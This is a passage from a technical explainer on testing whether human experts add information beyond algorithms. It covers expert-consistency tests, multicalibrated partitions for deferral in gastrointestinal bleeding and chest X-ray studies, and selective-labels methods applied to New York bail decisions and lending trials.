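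The test also does not identify the side information. It could plausibly be the use of blood thinners, but it could also be how pale the patient looks, their account of the bleeding, or whether anyone is at home to look after them. The result might not even reflect judgments about individual patients. The data come from three hospitals. If one of them receives sicker patients with the same nine values and also admits more freely, decisions and outcomes will be correlated even if no physician can distinguish between two such patients at the same hospital. Matching patients within hospitals would rule out this explanation.

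The test also does not show which patients benefit. In their 2024 paper on the same data, Alur and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups with identical inputs, most with only a handful of members. Suppose two patients in a group of four have an adverse outcome and the physician admits exactly those two. Chance alone would produce this one time in six. A fair test of all 669 groups at once would require a p-value below about 0.00007 in each, which a group of four can never reach. The evidence is strong only when the groups are pooled, and the routing policies the researchers later built for these patients needed larger groups.

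A failure to reject the null hypothesis proves even less. With 100 pairs, the test would not have rejected it for these same physicians at the usual 5% level. In simulations with 200 cases and 25 pairs, the test did not reach 80% power until the expert ordered about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. It will also miss an expert who has relevant information but draws the wrong conclusion from it, because swapping that expert's answers lowers the loss and pushes τ toward 1. A hospital that automated triage after an inconclusive test could discard knowledge that a larger sample would have revealed.

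### When the features are images or text

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes the ideal version of the test for chest X-rays. If two patients have identical X-rays and a physician can tell which of them has a collapsed lung, the physician must know something that is not in the image. But no two patients have identical X-rays, and with thousands of pixels, even the most similar images may differ in ways that matter.

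A common remedy is to replace each image or text with an embedding, a shorter list of numbers computed by a neural network, and to match cases on that. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, show how this can produce false rejections. If the embedding drops a detail that affects both the radiologist's answer and the outcome, the two remain correlated given the embedding, even though the radiologist used nothing but the image. The size of the spurious correlation is

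|λ| · √(R²_H · R²_Y).

R²_H is the share of the remaining variation in the expert's answer that the full image would explain, and R²_Y is the same share for the outcome. λ is the correlation between the two missing parts. If the embedding misses the same detail for both, and the shares are 20% and 10%, the spurious correlation is 0.14. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.03, so a test would almost always reject the null hypothesis.

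Thams and Lundborg propose setting an upper limit on √(R²_H · R²_Y) in advance and rejecting the null hypothesis only if the correlation is larger than that limit allows. The data cannot supply this limit, although a richer embedding can show that a proposed limit is too low. They also ran the ordinary test on text generated by a language model, where the null hypothesis was true by construction. Every embedding they tried biased the test, including the internal states of the model that wrote the text. A rejection based on an embedding is still informative about a model that receives only that embedding, but it is weak evidence that the expert knows something beyond the image.

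### Other tests of conditional independence

Every test of this kind needs some assumption. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test that keeps its false-positive rate at or below α for every continuous distribution can never detect real dependence with probability greater than α. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate the difficulty with a variable whose thirtieth decimal place affects two others. In the hospital example, the outcome and the physician's decision would both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a recorded lab value. The information is in X, but nobody would think to look there, so the physician would appear to have information the model lacks. Smoothness assumptions exclude such cases. The bleeding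 study has the advantage of using identical pairs, which avoid the problem.

The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters uses prediction instead of pairing. One model predicts the outcome from X, another predicts the expert's answer from X, and the test checks whether their errors are correlated. It can work with many features because any good prediction method will do. But it measures only the average correlation. If side information leads physicians in the right direction for younger patients and equally far in the wrong direction for older ones, the average is zero and the test misses the effect. Kernel tests, which use similarity between cases to check for dependence in particular regions of X, can detect such patterns.

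Both methods produce too many false positives when the prediction models are poor, because whatever the two models fail to learn about X stays in both sets of errors and looks like side information. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a kernel test with a usual target of 5% rejected a true null hypothesis 21% of the time when the same features drove both the predictions and the dependence under test, and 10% of the time when the features were separate. Training the models on one part of the data and testing on another does not fix this, because whatever a model fails to learn from the first part, it will also miss in the second. Tuning the kernel for maximum power can make the problem worse by focusing the test on the places where the models err most.

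Pairing is therefore safer when the inputs are few and coarse. With many features, close pairs are hard to find, so residual or kernel tests are more practical, but their rejections are less reliable when the models they depend on are poor.

### Adding the expert's answer to a model

A simpler check is to train one model on X and another on both X and H, then compare how well they predict cases left out of training. Alur and colleagues mention this as a complement to their test, but note that most learning methods do not provide a p-value with as clear a meaning. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a variant that compares the best payoff a decision-maker could achieve with and without knowing the human's action.

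Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, ran this check on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. For each pair, they fitted a logistic regression on the existing model's prediction, the radiologist's answer and the product of the two. They measured the result by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gives to the true label. Adding the radiologist's answer lowered log-loss by 0.387 on average, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the true label by about 1.5.

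That is a large gain, but it is probably not evidence of side information. The true label for each radiologist was the majority vote of the other four, who had read the same images. The gain most likely comes from radiologists seeing things in the X-ray that this model missed, and a better model might eliminate it. The check compares the expert with only one model's output, but when ExpertTest can find close enough pairs, it compares the expert with everything that can be computed from X. Shah and colleagues add that even a genuine gain in prediction does not help the hospital if it never changes what the hospital does.

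Alur and colleagues also suggest a test between these two extremes. It takes groups of patients within which no model in a chosen class F can do much to predict the outcome, and checks whether the expert's answers still vary with the outcome within those groups. A positive result shows that the expert's answers carry information about the outcome that no model in F captures. The test also identifies the groups in which the expert helps, which ExpertTest cannot do.

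## Finding the cases where expert judgment adds value

ExpertTest does not show which patients a hospital should send to its physicians, and groups of patients with identical inputs are too small to show it either. Patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford Score form larger groups. Alur and colleagues found that physicians' decisions still tracked adverse outcomes for most values of the score, including those just above and below 2 and those from 6 to 11. But patients with the same score can have quite different inputs, and a better model of those inputs might separate them without a physician. The researchers therefore looked for intermediate groups, in which no model from a chosen class F can tell the patients apart.

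### Indistinguishable subsets

A set S of cases is α-indistinguishable if every predictor f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

The covariance measures how far the predictions of f rise and fall with the outcome inside S. Predictions and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so it can never exceed 0.25, and a useful α is much smaller. If f gives yes-or-no answers, then within S

Cov(f(X), Y) = P(f(X) = 1) · (E[Y | f(X) = 1] − E[Y]).

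Suppose α is 0.005 and some rule in F flags half the patients in S. The rate of adverse outcomes among the flagged patients can differ from the average in S by at most one percentage point. The limit rises to ten points for a rule that flags only 5% of patients, so S can meet the definition and still contain small groups whose rates are far from the average.

The patients in S can have different inputs and even different risks. If F contains only the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, all patients with the same score form an indistinguishable subset with α = 0. But if F contains every function of X, all patients in a subset with α = 0 must have the same risk given X.

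An α-multicalibrated partition divides all cases into α-indistinguishable subsets. A patient's subset may be very informative, since adverse outcomes could be rare in one subset and almost certain in another. But once the hospital knows the subset, the models in F provide little more information about the patient's outcome.

Multicalibration comes from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor is calibrated if the outcome occurs in a share v of the cases to which it assigns a risk of v. A model that assigns every bleeding patient the average risk of 42% is therefore calibrated. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which also requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups, such as women or patients with liver disease. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an equivalent condition, which compares the real outcomes with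 simulated ones drawn from the predicted risks. The predictor is multicalibrated if nobody can tell the two apart using only the outcomes, the predictions and membership of any one of the groups.

### How to find the subsets

When F contains only a few models, grouping cases so that each model's predictions vary little within a group is enough, and it requires no training. If a model's predictions vary by at most 4α within a group, their standard deviation is at most 2α. The outcome's standard deviation is at most 1/2, so the covariance between the predictions and the outcome is at most the product of the two, α.

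A class such as all decision trees of a certain depth is too large for this and must be searched instead. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) uses boosting, which builds a strong predictor out of many weak ones. The algorithm keeps a current predictor g and rounds its predictions to a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.

1. Group the cases by their current prediction.
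2. In each group, find the model in F with the lowest squared error on that group's cases.
3. Replace the group's prediction with that model's predictions, round them and regroup the cases.
4. Stop when no model in F noticeably improves on g in any group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that g starts by predicting 0.4 for everyone. A shallow tree then splits the patients by hemoglobin, predicting 0.7 for one group and 0.2 for the other. In the next round, a tree fitted to the 0.7 group alone splits it by heart failure into groups with predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, while no tree improves on 0.2 in the other group. Patients who reach the same prediction through different splits are put in the same group.

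The final groups are indistinguishable because any remaining covariance could be used to reduce the error. If the product f(X)·(Y − v) averages at least α in the group with prediction v, then adding a suitable multiple of f to v lowers the group's squared error by at least α². Once no model can lower the error by α², the groups are 2α-indistinguishable. This argument requires F to contain rescaled and shifted versions of its models. The search must end because each round lowers the squared error, which cannot go below zero.

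### Using the expert's answer inside each subset

Once they have the partition, Alur and colleagues use past cases to regress Y on H separately in each subset. For a new case, the system uses the features X only to look up the subset, then applies that subset's regression to the expert's answer.

If H is a yes-or-no decision, each regression only has to estimate two rates. Suppose half the patients in a subset have an adverse outcome, and physicians admit half of all patients in the subset. The adverse outcome rate is 60% among those admitted and 40% among those sent home. The system then predicts 60% for admitted patients and 40% for the others, instead of 50% for everyone, and its mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

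Alur and colleagues prove that, in every subset k and for every f in F,

E_k[(Y − γ_k − β_k·H)²] + 4·Cov_k(Y, H)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α.

Here E_k and Cov_k are the average and covariance within subset k, and γ_k and β_k are the intercept and slope of that subset's regression. The regression's squared error is therefore lower than that of any model in F by at least 4·Cov_k(Y, H)² − 2α, where the 2α term allows for the partition being only approximate.

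To see why, start with the squared error of some f within the subset, which equals

Var(Y) + Var(f(X)) − 2·Cov(f(X), Y) + (E[Y] − E[f(X)])².

Only the covariance term can bring this below Var(Y), and by no more than 2α. Predicting the subset's average for everyone has an error of exactly Var(Y), so it comes within 2α of the best model in F. Regressing Y on H then lowers the error from Var(Y) by Cov(Y, H)²/Var(H), a standard property of linear regression. The factor of 4 comes from dividing by Var(H). Because H lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, reached when half its values are 0 and half are 1, so dividing by it multiplies by at least 4.

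In the invented subset the covariance is 0.05, so the bound is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, which equals the actual reduction in error. The bound is further below the actual reduction when experts nearly always give the same answer. For example, if physicians admit 90% of a subset, and the adverse outcome rate is 50% among those admitted and 10% among the rest, the bound is 0.005 but the regression reduces error by 0.014.

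Because the formula squares the covariance, an expert who is consistently wrong helps as much as one who is consistently right. The regression reverses the wrong expert's answers by giving them a negative slope, whereas ExpertTest would not detect any value in them. When the covariance is zero, so is the slope, and the expert's answers don't affect the prediction. A similar guarantee holds for free-text notes if a model first turns them into a prediction that no rescaling or shifting would improve.

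### Ruling out every model in the class

A hospital might suspect that its physicians' decisions only reproduce what some simple rule could have told it. For a class F of yes-or-no predictors, Alur and colleagues derive a test of this suspicion. Suppose that in subset k some f in F fully accounts for the physicians' signal, so that H gives no further information about Y once f(X) is known. Then

|Cov_k(Y, H)| ≤ √(α/2).

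A larger covariance is a certificate that no predictor in F accounts for the signal in that subset.

If f accounts for the signal, the decision and the outcome can covary only because both vary with f. But the outcome hardly varies with f in an indistinguishable subset. The variance of the average outcome given f is at most 2α, and that of the average decision given f is at most 1/4. The covariance is therefore at most the square root of the product of these variances, √(α/2).

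With α = 0.005, the invented subset is right at the threshold of 0.05. Above the threshold, 4·Cov² exceeds 2α, so the certificate applies in exactly those subsets where the theorem guarantees an improvement over every model in F.

### Chest X-rays on which every algorithm agrees

Alur and colleagues tried the method on the diagnosis of atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. F consisted of eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition, trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists had read a separate set of 500 X-rays. The researchers used the majority vote of five as the true label and compared the other three with the algorithms. Over all 500 images, they found no significant difference in performance.

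They then described each X-ray by the eight algorithms' yes-or-no answers and clustered X-rays with similar answers. In one cluster of 148 X-rays, 29.6% of the total, all eight algorithms labeled every X-ray positive. The algorithms' answers do not vary within this cluster, so their covariance with the outcome is exactly zero. The published rates imply the following counts.

| Reader | Cases of atelectasis found (of 106) | Negatives recognized (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
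|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

All three radiologists identified some true negatives that the algorithms missed, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these images. That conclusion depends on their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a rescaled covariance that is zero for any reader who gives the same answer every time. By simple accuracy, two radiologists beat the algorithms by one image and the third did worse. There would be almost no reason to design a router to defer to them if it counted all errors equally.

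The radiologists' answers are still informative. In this subset, 79% of patients had atelectasis when Radiologist 1 answered "positive," and 49% did when the answer was "negative." Using these two rates instead of the subset's average of 72% would lower the squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. This gain comes from combining the radiologist's answer with the knowledge that the patient is in the subset, and letting the radiologist decide the case alone would lose most of it.

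The radiologists saw only the image, which the algorithms also had, so they made better use of the same X rather than drawing on side information. Alur and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on what radiologists could add, since in practice a physician might also examine the patient. But the result may overstate the radiologists' advantage. The true labels come from other radiologists who looked at the same images, so habits that radiologists share could count as accuracy. The clustering also used only the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and their underlying scores might have separated some of the 148 images.

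For two other conditions, pleural effusion and consolidation, at least two of the three radiologists did better than the algorithms on a sizable minority of patients. Results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs looked similar, but the sample was too small to be sure.

### Photographs of escape-room teams

A second study in the same paper used photographs of teams that had just attempted an escape room, a game in which a group solves puzzles to get out. Volunteers guessed from each photo whether that team had succeeded. Some had no training, and others first saw four, eight or twelve labeled examples. The algorithms received 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling.

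F was the class of regression trees up to five levels deep. The boosted predictor was right for 72.2% of the photos, against 67.3% for the best group of volunteers. Yet in all three subsets with test photos, the guesses of all four groups of volunteers correlated with the outcome. Unlike the radiologists, the volunteers could see information that was not in X, because its 33 numbers leave out most of a photograph. The study can't show whether they used that information or combined the recorded features in ways that a five-level tree cannot.

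### Three choices for each subset of bleeding patients

For the patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, Alur and colleagues took F to be regression trees up to three levels deep, which could use the nine inputs and the Glasgow-Blatchford Score itself. Boosting on 2,893 patients produced seven subsets, and they kept the other 724 patients for testing. Physicians' decisions remained correlated with adverse outcomes within the subsets, most strongly in the fourth.

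Adding those decisions to the predictions still had little measurable effect. Predicting each subset's average gave a mean squared error of 0.1442 on the test patients (95% confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609), while regressing on the physicians' decisions gave 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541). Alur and colleagues report no significant improvement. Comparing the two errors directly would be a more sensitive test than checking whether the intervals overlap, because both methods make many of their errors on the same patients. Even so, a reduction of about 5% is modest. One reason is that physicians admitted most patients, so their decisions hardly varied in some subsets. In the highest-risk subset they admitted everyone, so their decisions could not improve the predictions there.

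The subsets are more useful for routing. No model in F can separate the patients within a subset, so it makes sense to treat them all alike unless a physician decides. For each subset, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or defer to the physician. With seven subsets, these three choices give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies, few enough for a hospital to list them all and compare their error rates and workloads. The researchers singled out two of these policies.

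| Policy | Decisions automated | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide every case | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit everyone in the highest-risk subset, defer the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Defer in the fourth subset only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automating 7.6% of decisions changes no outcome in these data, because the policy admits the same patients as the physicians did. The benefits are that automation saves some time and ensures that no patient with a predicted risk of 90% or more goes home through an oversight.

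Among 1,000 patients like these, the policy that automates 86% would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but send home about 10 more patients who go on to have an adverse outcome. This policy would not meet US and international guidelines, which say that an algorithm used for this purpose should have a true positive rate of at least 99%.

Most of the drop in the false positive rate from 77.0% to 53.6% comes from automation. The simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 2 has a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 57% on the full dataset with no physician involved, so the physicians' judgment in the fourth subset accounts for a few points at most. The estimates are also fragile. The test set has roughly 300 patients with an adverse outcome, so true positive rates of 99.7% and 97.4% correspond to about one missed patient and about eight. The researchers evaluated all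 2,187 policies on these same patients, so a policy that stands out will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

### When physicians choose which predictions to follow

In many hospitals the physician decides when to rely on the algorithm, which reverses the usual direction of deferral. Alur and colleagues give the example of one physician who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. Because the two physicians use the algorithm for different groups of patients, the best score for one group may not be the best for the other.

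A multicalibrated partition can serve both. Let π(X) be 1 when a physician follows the algorithm, and suppose that each physician's habit belongs to some simple class of rules. If the partition is multicalibrated for those rules and for their products with the models in F, then predicting the subset's average is nearly optimal for every such physician. On the patients for whom the physician follows the algorithm, its squared error exceeds that of any f in F by at most

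6α / P_k(π(X) = 1).

With α = 0.005, the allowance is 0.06 for a physician who follows the algorithm half the time and 0.3 for one who follows it a tenth of the time. An allowance of 0.3 is useless, because predicting 0.5 for everyone never gives a squared error above 0.25.

The theorem's guarantee covers only habits that depend on X alone. It does not apply when a physician overrides the score because the patient looks pale, since that decision also depends on U. Such overrides are the most likely to be worth having.

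### What the subsets depend on

Different partitions can satisfy the same definition for the same data and F, and they may lead the hospital to defer to physicians on different patients. Alur and colleagues offer no way to choose among them, and they cannot confirm from the data that their seven subsets are indistinguishable. But a hospital can use new patients to check whether physicians' decisions track the outcome in a given subset, and that check is valid however the hospital arrived at the subset.

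The method needs enough patients in each subset. The boosting algorithm could update a group only if it had at least 50 members. With 724 test patients in seven subsets, the average subset has about 100, and a correlation estimated from 100 patients is typically off by about 0.1. Splitting the patients more finely would locate the physicians' advantage more precisely but make it harder to detect.

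Interpretation depends most on the choice of F. A tree with three levels can use at most three facts about any one patient. A physician who combined four recorded facts could therefore appear to add something that no tree in F captures, even without side information. ExpertTest provides separate evidence that these physicians have side information.

Globus-Harris and colleagues show how rich F would have to be to remove this ambiguity. In any group of cases where the risk given X varies, some model in F must predict better than the best constant. Boosting then converges to the best possible prediction from X, so all patients in a final subset have the same risk given X. Within such a subset, the answers of an expert who used only X would not covary with the outcome, so any remaining covariance would have to come from side information. A large F may still not be rich enough. If it contained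 only rules that flag patients at random, predicting the overall average for everyone would count as approximately multicalibrated, however predictable the outcome was.

Even a perfect partition of the input space X would not remove the loss a router incurs when the human has information it cannot see. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a router must be calibrated finely enough to locate where the human and the model each perform better. A more expert human requires finer calibration, and the necessary calibration becomes unattainable when the human relies on side information.

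They also note that combining the two predictions loses information. An expert may privately think a patient has a 70% chance of needing care but report only "admit," which doesn't distinguish 70% from 95%. For this reason, the combined predictions in their analysis keep the model's calibration but not the human's. A hospital might therefore learn more from each subset by asking physicians for probabilities, but only if they could state them reliably, and people are generally bad at this.

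### Grouping cases by what the expert believes

One response is to let the groups depend on the expert's belief as well as on X. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, whose work was the starting point for Nalisnick and colleagues, recommend this when an AI advises a person with side information. They say the AI's confidence should be calibrated separately for cases where the person is confident and cases where the person is doubtful. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea in a card game. Adjusting the AI's confidence using data from earlier participants reduced the average misalignment between its confidence and the participants' own by a third, and the largest misalignment by almost half.

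*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) extends the principle to a conversation. The model and the human have different features, and they take turns stating a prediction until their predictions are within ε of each other. Each party's predictions must be calibrated given the other's latest one, a much weaker requirement than perfect rationality. On all but a share δ of days, they then agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, and the final prediction has a lower squared error than either party's first one. The bound is loose, since agreeing to within 0.1 on 90% of days could take 1,000 rounds. These methods can use side information that a partition of X cannot, but the system has to consult the expert about every case before it can assign the case to a group.

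### Identifying the information itself

A hospital can know where experts add value without knowing what information they have. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it raises the best achievable payoff beyond what the existing decisions already allow. The paper calculates this value both on average over all cases and for individual cases, so a hospital can search for useful information without first dividing up X.

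*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to search for expert information that another model's estimate misses. In one application, a vision model estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has a heart problem, and the language model reads the radiology report for findings that the estimate does not reflect. The method first lists the findings that occur in the reports and estimates how each one changes the probability of the outcome, given the vision model's estimate. For each training case, it picks the smallest set of findings that improves the decision as much as possible. It trains the language model to produce these sets, then rewards it in proportion to how much its findings improve the decision. A finding that is not in the report gets no reward, which discourages the model from inventing findings.

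To check the method against a known answer, the researchers generated outcomes from a full set of report findings, then withheld two of those findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, from the recommending model. The language model recovered the missing information. In controlled studies, the findings it selected also improved decisions by people and by another language model.

The method can find only information that someone has written down, such as a mention of blood thinners in a physician's notes, so it misses a patient's pallor if nobody recorded it.

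## When the expert's decisions shape the data

ExpertTest requires the outcome of every case, whatever the expert decided. The bleeding study came close to meeting this requirement, because the hospitals could see which discharged patients came back. Courts are further from meeting it, because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have appeared in court if released.

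### Outcomes that only a release reveals

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Let Y be 1 if the defendant would miss court when released, and let H be 1 if the judge releases them. The records contain Y only when H = 1, so a model trained on them estimates P(Y | X, H = 1) instead of P(Y | X).

Side information can make these two probabilities very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss court. The judge jails the other 40 because of how they answered questions in the courtroom, and 20 of them would have missed court. The model learns a risk of 10% from the released defendants, but the true risk for all 100 is 26%. The better the judge's side information, the more the records understate the risk of releasing everyone.

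The swap test also can't be used with selective labels, because it needs outcomes for pairs of similar cases that the expert decided differently. In a bail dataset, every such pair includes a jailed defendant, who has no recorded outcome.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the experts use only the information in the records. Many of these corrections give extra weight to recorded outcomes from the kinds of cases that rarely have one. If every judge jails every defendant with a certain criminal record, there are no recorded outcomes for those defendants to weight.

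### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a four-step method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a court assigns cases at random, lenient and strict judges receive defendants who are similar on average, even in traits that nobody records.

1. Take the defendants released by the most lenient judge.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest, as if the model had jailed them, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
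4. Count the remaining defendants who missed court, divide by the lenient judge's whole caseload, and compare this failure rate with the stricter judge's.

The calculation requires no guesses about jailed defendants because it only "jails" people whom a judge released. In this invented example, each judge has 1,000 defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
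| Lenient judge | 900 | 150 | 15% |
| Strict judge | 800 | 120 | 12% |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails the 100 riskiest | 800 | 90 | 9% |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 30 missed court appearances. Using the model to choose the same number of people to jail prevents 60, although the model has only the files and the strict judge met every defendant.

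The last row, however, combines the lenient judge's decisions with the model's. The judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of something that came up in the courtroom, and the calculation keeps those decisions. If the model decided all 1,000 cases alone, it might release some of those 100. Contraction predicts the result of the model deciding alone well only if the model would jail most of the same people. It also can't evaluate a release rate above 90%, because no judge in the example released a larger share.

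### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which New York City judges decided whether to release a defendant. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict missed appearances from the current charge, the criminal record and age. They then compared groups of judges using a method called contraction. The additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than only from the next-riskiest defendants.

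The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model chose whom to release. The model could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed appearances. This simulation requires a stronger assumption than contraction does, because the model releases some people judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files.

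Unrecorded facts can overturn such a result more easily when the two groups' estimated risks are close. Suppose the model jails 100 people whom judges released, 56 of whom missed court, and releases 100 whom judges jailed, with a predicted risk of 10%. The exchange prevents missed appearances as long as fewer than 56 of the second group would miss court, which is 5.6 times the prediction. Judges would need very good courtroom information to pick out a group whose risk was that much higher than predicted. But if the model jails defendants with a risk of 30% and releases others with a predicted risk of 25%, the gain disappears once the second group's true risk is a fifth higher than predicted.

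Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions from the files alone. Ranking defendants by this imitation gave better results than the judges' own decisions. The imitation leaves out influences missing from the files, such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance, and the researchers concluded that these added more noise than information. This conclusion is about judges on average, so some may still have used courtroom information well.

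Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, argues that reading such pooled comparisons as evidence of mistakes requires three assumptions. Judges' preferences must not depend on the defendant's characteristics, all judges must have the same preferences, and all must have equally good private information. Each assumption could be false. A judge might knowingly release a risky 19-year-old out of leniency toward the young, which raises the failure rate even though the judge mispredicted nothing. And if the lenient judge in the contraction example is better at reading people than the strict judge, part of the model's apparent advantage comes from the lenient judge's skill.

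### Could any side information justify the decisions?

Rambachan's own method examines one judge at a time and lets the judge have any side information whatsoever. It starts from how a judge with accurate beliefs would behave. The judge estimates each defendant's risk from the file and the courtroom, releases those below some threshold and jails those above it. Any group of released defendants then has an average risk at or below the threshold, and any group of jailed defendants has an average risk at or above it. So for defendants to whom the judge applies the same threshold,

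max_x P(Y = 1 | H = 1, X = x) ≤ min_x P(Y = 1 | H = 0, X = x).

Side information affects which defendants are released, but it can't reverse this inequality. The right-hand side is unknown because it concerns jailed defendants, so Rambachan replaces it with the highest value the data allow. If the inequality still fails, no side information could justify the judge's decisions.

Lenient judges' decisions provide the upper bound. In another invented example, the most lenient judges release 95% of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk, and 4% of the whole group are released and miss court. The group's risk is therefore at most 9%, even if all of the jailed 5% would have missed court. A strict judge with the same mix of defendants releases 80%, and 3% of the group are released and miss court. The jailed 20% can add at most 6 percentage points, so at most 30% of them would have missed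 court. If the same judge releases high-risk defendants who miss court 40% of the time, the judge is jailing the wrong people.

This argument needs limits on both the judge's preferences and the missing outcomes. Rambachan proves that if the missing outcomes can take any value, any pattern of decisions can be justified, since the judge might have learned in the courtroom exactly who would abscond. The same is true if every recorded feature can affect what the judge wants, as long as the jailed defendants could be at least as risky as the released ones with the same features.

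Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had decided 243,118 in total. Dividing defendants by every combination of recorded features would have left about four cases per group, so the researchers grouped them by tenths of predicted risk. They let each judge's threshold depend on the defendant's race and age. They found that 20% of the judges failed the test after a correction for testing 25 of them, and 48% failed without it. Under other assumptions about what could affect the threshold, the corrected share of judges who failed ranged from 24% to 32%.

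They also tried a different limit on the missing outcomes, assuming that jailed defendants' risk was at most a chosen multiple of released defendants' risk. A large share of judges still failed at multiples up to ten. Courtroom information would have to be extraordinarily good to account for those judges' decisions.

For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. When the researchers tested only the middle six tenths, every judge passed. The judges who failed seem to treat defendants with very low and very high predicted risk too much alike.

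A deferral system could use this pattern by letting a model decide the extreme cases and sending the rest to the judge. Rambachan estimates that automating only the extreme decisions where judges make mistakes would never do worse than the judges and could improve the worst-case result, a weighted sum of missed appearances and detentions, by up to 20%. Replacing these judges entirely could make the result up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. But passing the test for defendants with mid-range predicted risk does not show that judges know something useful about them. Those defendants' predicted risks are close together, so a judge would have to misrank them badly before the test could detect it.

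Side information can also change what the judge wants. Rambachan and Ludwig mention unrecorded family circumstances. A judge may be reluctant to jail a young child's only carer, and that carer may also be more likely to miss a hearing. The judge could predict that risk correctly, accept it, and still fail the test. A failure therefore means that the judge either predicts badly or has preferences that depend on something the test excludes. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, so current judges may behave differently.

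### Comparing people and AI in a randomized trial

Lenders face selective labels too, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomized trial. Only some loan officers receive AI recommendations, but an officer makes every decision.

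The trial can measure exactly how much the recommendations improve or worsen the officers' decisions. The number of good applicants that officers turn away equals the total number of good applicants minus the number they approve. Nobody knows the total, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out in the comparison. This works even if officers rely on impressions they never write down. It assumes that AI involvement affects an applicant's repayment only by changing whether they get the loan.

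If the lender wants to let the AI decide alone, the trial can only give a range. The uncertainty comes from applicants whom the AI would approve and the officers rejected. Let a default cost 1 and the rejection of a good applicant cost ℓ. An applicant in this group makes the AI worse than the officer by 1 if they would default, and better by ℓ if they would repay. With a single group of officers, the range for the difference in average cost therefore has width

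(1 + ℓ) · P(officer rejects and AI approves).

Using both groups of officers narrows this range. Suppose the AI would approve 70 of every 100 applicants. Cautious officers approve 50 of those 70, of whom 46 repay and 4 default. Lenient officers approve 55 of the 70, of whom 44 repay and 11 default. Since the two groups see similar applicants, at least 46 of the 70 would repay and at least 11 would default. That leaves 13 unknown, compared with 15 if the lender uses only the lenient officers' data. D'Amour notes that this improves on the earlier approach of comparing the AI with the most lenient decision-maker.

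### Actions that change the outcome

A judge's decision determines whether the court sees how a defendant behaves on release, while a college advisor's decision is meant to change how the student does. *Discretion in the Loop* examines advisors' decisions at Georgia State University, using data from a randomized trial of a program that combined frequent advising with algorithmic alerts about students at risk.

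Among students who entered in 2016, the trial assigned 520 to the program and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the program had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Of the eleven institutions that ran the trial, only Georgia State found significant benefits. The trial shows that the program as a whole helped there, but it can't separate the effect of the advisors' judgment from the effects of the alerts or the extra meetings, because it did not randomize what advisors did in each meeting.

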